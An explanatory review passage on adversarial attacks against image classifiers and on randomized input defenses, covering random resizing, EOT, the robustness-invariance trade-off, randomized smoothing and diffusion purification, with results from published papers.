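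In March 2018, Xie, Zhang and colleagues, who had built the defense, published another attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). They put random resizing and padding inside an iterative attack to make its adversarial examples transfer better. They computed the attack on eight networks, again including the one in their entry, using the competition's budgets, ten steps and a 40% chance of a random transformation at each step. The table shows how often two versions of the attack, both using momentum, fooled the adversarially trained network and the full entry.

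| Attack | Network alone | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Without random transformations | 95.4% | 45.7% |
| With random transformations | 92.4% | 69.8% |

The entry's additions saved about 50 of every 100 pictures from the attack without transformations, but only about 23 from the attack with transformations. That is a large loss for a modest change to the attack, since an attack of this kind uses only about four transformed versions of each picture. Xie and colleagues say their method differs from EOT because it does not average over transformations within a step and it targets unknown models.

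An attacker did not even need the weights of the entry's network. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 90.3% against six defenses, including this one, using adversarial examples computed only on four ordinary networks. That average means the attack fooled this defense on at least 41.8% of pictures, even if it succeeded every time against the other five.

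Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed their results to the researchers whose defenses they attacked, and they thank Cihang Xie for discussing the method with them. But the paper on input diversity does not cite their attack, and the competition report, posted at the end of March 2018, still included the claim that informed attackers could not completely break the defense. Researchers have continued to use random resizing and padding to strengthen attacks. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes the technique as a way to optimize the expected loss over transformed inputs, and finds that it can backfire when the network used to compute the attack is robust.

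## Can random input transformations protect a classifier at all?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged many gradients at each step because the defense was random. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that breaking random resizing and padding did not require the averaging. They were testing an assumption often made by designers of later defenses, that randomness at least increases the computation an attack needs. They also argued that random transformations protect a classifier only to the extent that they disrupt its predictions.

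### An ordinary attack was enough

According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the 2018 attack ran 1,000 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 with a step size of 0.1. It averaged the gradients from 30 random patterns at each step, for a total of 30,000 gradients per picture. Gao and colleagues reran it against Inception-v3 with 200 steps and one pattern per step, and changed nothing else. The attack still succeeded on 100% of pictures, using only 200 gradients for each.

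An ordinary iterative attack passes the picture through the defense again at every step, so each step uses a new random pattern. If raising a pixel helps the attack under 70% of patterns and lowering it helps under the rest, then 100 small steps of equal size raise the pixel about 70 times and lower it about 30, leaving it about 40 steps higher. The attack therefore averages over the patterns across its steps instead of within each one.

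The step size complicates this explanation. If 0.1 is on the same scale as the budget of 0.031, a single step can move a pixel across the entire allowed range, so earlier steps have little effect on the final image. The attack may then have worked mainly because the patterns are so similar that a gradient computed for one is useful for most of the others. The FGSM results in the defense's original tests also suggested this. The appendix also gives the range of sizes as 200 to 330 pixels, not 299 to 330. Unless this is a misprint, the attack succeeded against more varied patterns than the real defense produces.

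Other random defenses were similarly weak. One classifies random crops of the picture. Gao and colleagues cut the number of gradients used to attack it from 30,000 to 1,000 and still succeeded 99% of the time. Another rotates the picture randomly by up to 90 degrees either way. They broke it with 100% success using 50 gradients, whether they took 50 steps with one gradient each or ten steps with five.

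Averaging gradients within a step started to help when the randomness was much stronger. In one test, the defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker had to make the classifier output a chosen label. With 1,000 gradients, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten per step and 34.8% when it used one per step.

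### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A defender could respond by adding more randomness. The network would then misclassify many clean pictures, so the defender would have to retrain it on randomly transformed ones. Retraining makes the network invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer whichever transformation is applied. But a transformation that no longer affects the answer no longer hinders the attacker either.

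Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sees a single number $x$. Half the inputs have the label +1 and come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other half have the label −1 and come from the same distribution centered on −1. The best classifier without a defense returns the sign of $x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An attacker who can shift $x$ by up to ε can overturn any correct answer for which $x$ lies within ε of zero. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correct answers that survive:

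$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}$$

The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to $x$. This moves the centers of the two groups to 0 and 2 and doubles their variance. A classifier that still divides the groups at zero now gets half of the lower group wrong, but most of the upper group lies safely far from the dividing line. Retraining moves the line to 1, midway between the groups. A majority vote over many random draws then cancels the noise and restores the original classifier. With ε = 0.5, their formulas give these results:

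| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random defense, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random defense, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random defense, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Robust accuracy rises when the defense makes the classifier less reliable, and falls again as retraining and voting restore its reliability. In the last column, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack drops from 69.1% to 60.9%. The defense seems to help only because it gets many vulnerable inputs wrong before any attack, which removes them from the robust accuracy count. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness to the errors that such defenses introduce.

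They prove that robustness strictly decreases as invariance grows in this setting, with ε and the noise variance both fixed at 1. The theorem does not cover image classifiers, so the evidence for those is experimental. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Retraining raised the network's clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success rate of a targeted attack from 1.1% to 29.5%. Before retraining, the network resisted the attack but classified images little better than chance. After retraining, the attack still failed about 70% of the time, so noise of this strength left some resistance.

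Random resizing and padding barely changes the networks' predictions on clean images, so the defense needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. By this argument, the same near-invariance is why it offers so little protection.

The argument has a gap, though, because full invariance would have to hold for adversarial examples as well as clean pictures. In the original tests, many adversarial examples stopped working when they were resized slightly. Gao and colleagues accept that a defense could avoid the trade-off if its randomness disturbed only adversarial inputs. Random resizing seemed to do this until attackers used EOT to make pictures whose wrong label was about as stable as the right label of a clean picture.

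### What the defense's authors did next

Xie and colleagues' input-diversity attack, which used random resizing and padding to fool classifiers, succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against the top three competition defenses and three baselines, compared with 66.4% for the method that won the competition's attack tracks. The whole gain came from the three defenses. Success rose from 14.9% to 20.0% against the Tsinghua entry and from 46.6% to 64.4% against Anil Thomas's, but fell slightly against each baseline. The team also tried rotating and flipping the images, but resizing and padding produced the adversarial examples that transferred best.

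Cihang Xie turned to adversarial training for defense. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained networks only on adversarial examples, made with 30 steps of PGD, and added blocks inside the network that smooth its intermediate results. Under a targeted white-box attack of 2,000 steps at ε = 16/255, their network classified 42.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The same network without the smoothing blocks reached 39.2%, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

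This protection took a lot of compute to train, about 52 hours on 128 GPUs for the version without the blocks. With the blocks, it also lowered accuracy on clean images to 65.3%, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training.

A related network won the defense track of the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses 2018, a separate contest from the Adversarial Vision Challenge. A defense got credit for a picture only if it correctly labeled the versions made by all 48 attackers, who could change each pixel by up to 32/255. The winner scored 50.6%, the runner-up scored 40.8%, and no other entry reached 10%. When Xie, Wu and their coauthors tested the 2017 winner under the same rule against five of the best 2017 attacks, it scored 0.04%. The 2018 winner classified each picture in a single pass through one network, without averaging over random versions.

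### Where randomness does help

Randomness makes an attack harder when the attacker can try only a few inputs or does not know the transformation. The classifier's answers vary from one query to the next, which hides the effect of small changes to the picture. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and his coauthors accept this benefit but say they found no evidence that such defenses work in the white-box setting, apart from the guarantees of randomized smoothing.

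An attacker can average the noise away by repeating each query. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attack that sees only the network's output scores. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against a defense that adds random noise to the input. The paper's own defense, which randomizes the output scores instead, held up better.

Against transferred examples, the benefit depends on the attack. It was large in the 2017 competition. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) still tests random resizing and padding, but shows a much smaller benefit. Examples computed on Inception v3 with the input-diversity method fooled the defense 8.0% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the ensemble adversarially trained network alone. With another method, the figures were 12.0% and 12.8%. Adversarial training apparently provided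 most of the protection in both cases.

A larger random space can also delay attackers. BaRT, a defense published in 2019, draws from 25 kinds of transformation, randomizes the settings of each, and applies several in random order. Researchers needed three years and a complicated attack to break it. Some of that delay probably reflects how hard BaRT is to analyze and run rather than how secure it is. *DRIFT* (2025) reports accuracy below 10% for BaRT on two networks under adaptive attacks.

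Random resizing is still in use as a defense. *MOAT* (2026) resizes pictures at random to protect vision transformers, a newer type of network, from inputs designed to waste computation. It argues that an attacker would need EOT, which would take much more computation. The 200-gradient attack gives reason to doubt this, although the two attacks have different aims and *MOAT* also rounds values to make gradients less reliable.

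Randomized smoothing has a stronger claim, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if this label wins a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

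can change the result. The length of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $R$ is about 1.16. Changing every value of a 299 by 299 color picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 16.2, about 14 times $R$. The guarantee therefore covers only a small part of the budget that attackers had in the competition. More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. The ImageNet networks that Gao and colleagues used for smoothing classified 67% of noisy pictures correctly at σ = 0.25 and 57% at σ = 0.5, while an ordinary network of the same type classified 75.9% of clean pictures correctly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defenses as often impractical because they need so much computation.

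### Diffusion purification

Much of the recent work on randomized defenses uses diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. The best-known of these defenses, DiffPure (2022), adds random noise to the input image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

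Gao and colleagues argued in 2022 that DiffPure fits their trade-off, because adding noise reduces invariance and removing the noise restores it. They suspected that DiffPure's designers had used attacks that were too weak, but they lacked the computing power to check, because attacking eight CIFAR-10 pictures took several hours on one of their graphics cards.

Later evaluations largely confirmed the suspicion. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in earlier computations of the gradient through the diffusion model. At ε = 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures fell to 39.5% when the defense took a majority vote over ten purified copies, and to 17.2% when the attacker needed only one wrong answer among the ten. The second test is stricter, but it is the relevant one if an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a similar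 worst-case measure on another diffusion purifier and found 14.1% accuracy, in a test on 64 pictures that took two data-center GPUs two days.

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining protection is real. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when the attack also used EOT. When they fixed the random draws and computed the attack's gradients with the same draws, accuracy fell to 23.7%. They regard the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute most of the rest to misleading gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise concluded that the method depends on randomness to evade attacks and does little to remove perturbations.

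A white-box attacker normally cannot know the random draws, however, so the accuracy that unpredictability adds may still help in practice. Diffusion purification certainly involves much more randomness than random resizing. Yuezhang and Wei found that the diffusion model's noise affected the purified picture about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

Even a majority vote failed when Kassis and colleagues replaced the pixel budget with a limit on perceptual difference and spread smooth changes over neighboring pixels. DiffPure, voting over 128 purified copies, fell to about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, as accuracy was only 0.8%. These attacks fall outside the ε budget that most defenses are designed for, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it if people cannot see the difference.

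Purification still works well against attackers who do not prepare for it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that DiffPure restored much of the accuracy lost to adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone. Random resizing had a similar effect in the 2017 competition.

The best recent results under adaptive attack come from purifiers that repeatedly adjust the image toward what a diffusion model scores as natural. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT at ε = 8/255, compared with 65% to 66% for three adversarially trained networks. Under the smooth perturbations from *DiffBreak*, a version of the purifier with an added model of adversarial perturbations kept 90.1% accuracy, while two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0%.

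These are the designers' own tests, and the one with smooth perturbations used only 64 pictures. A simpler version of the method fell from 88.3% to 71.1% under a different attack that computed gradients through the whole purification process, although the version with the added model kept 87.5%. An earlier purifier, MimicDiffusion, also had a reported score of more than 92%, but Kassis and colleagues reduced that to about 26% under a majority vote once they included a part of the gradient that its designers had left out. The new purifiers look promising, but they need the same kind of independent attack before anyone relies on them.
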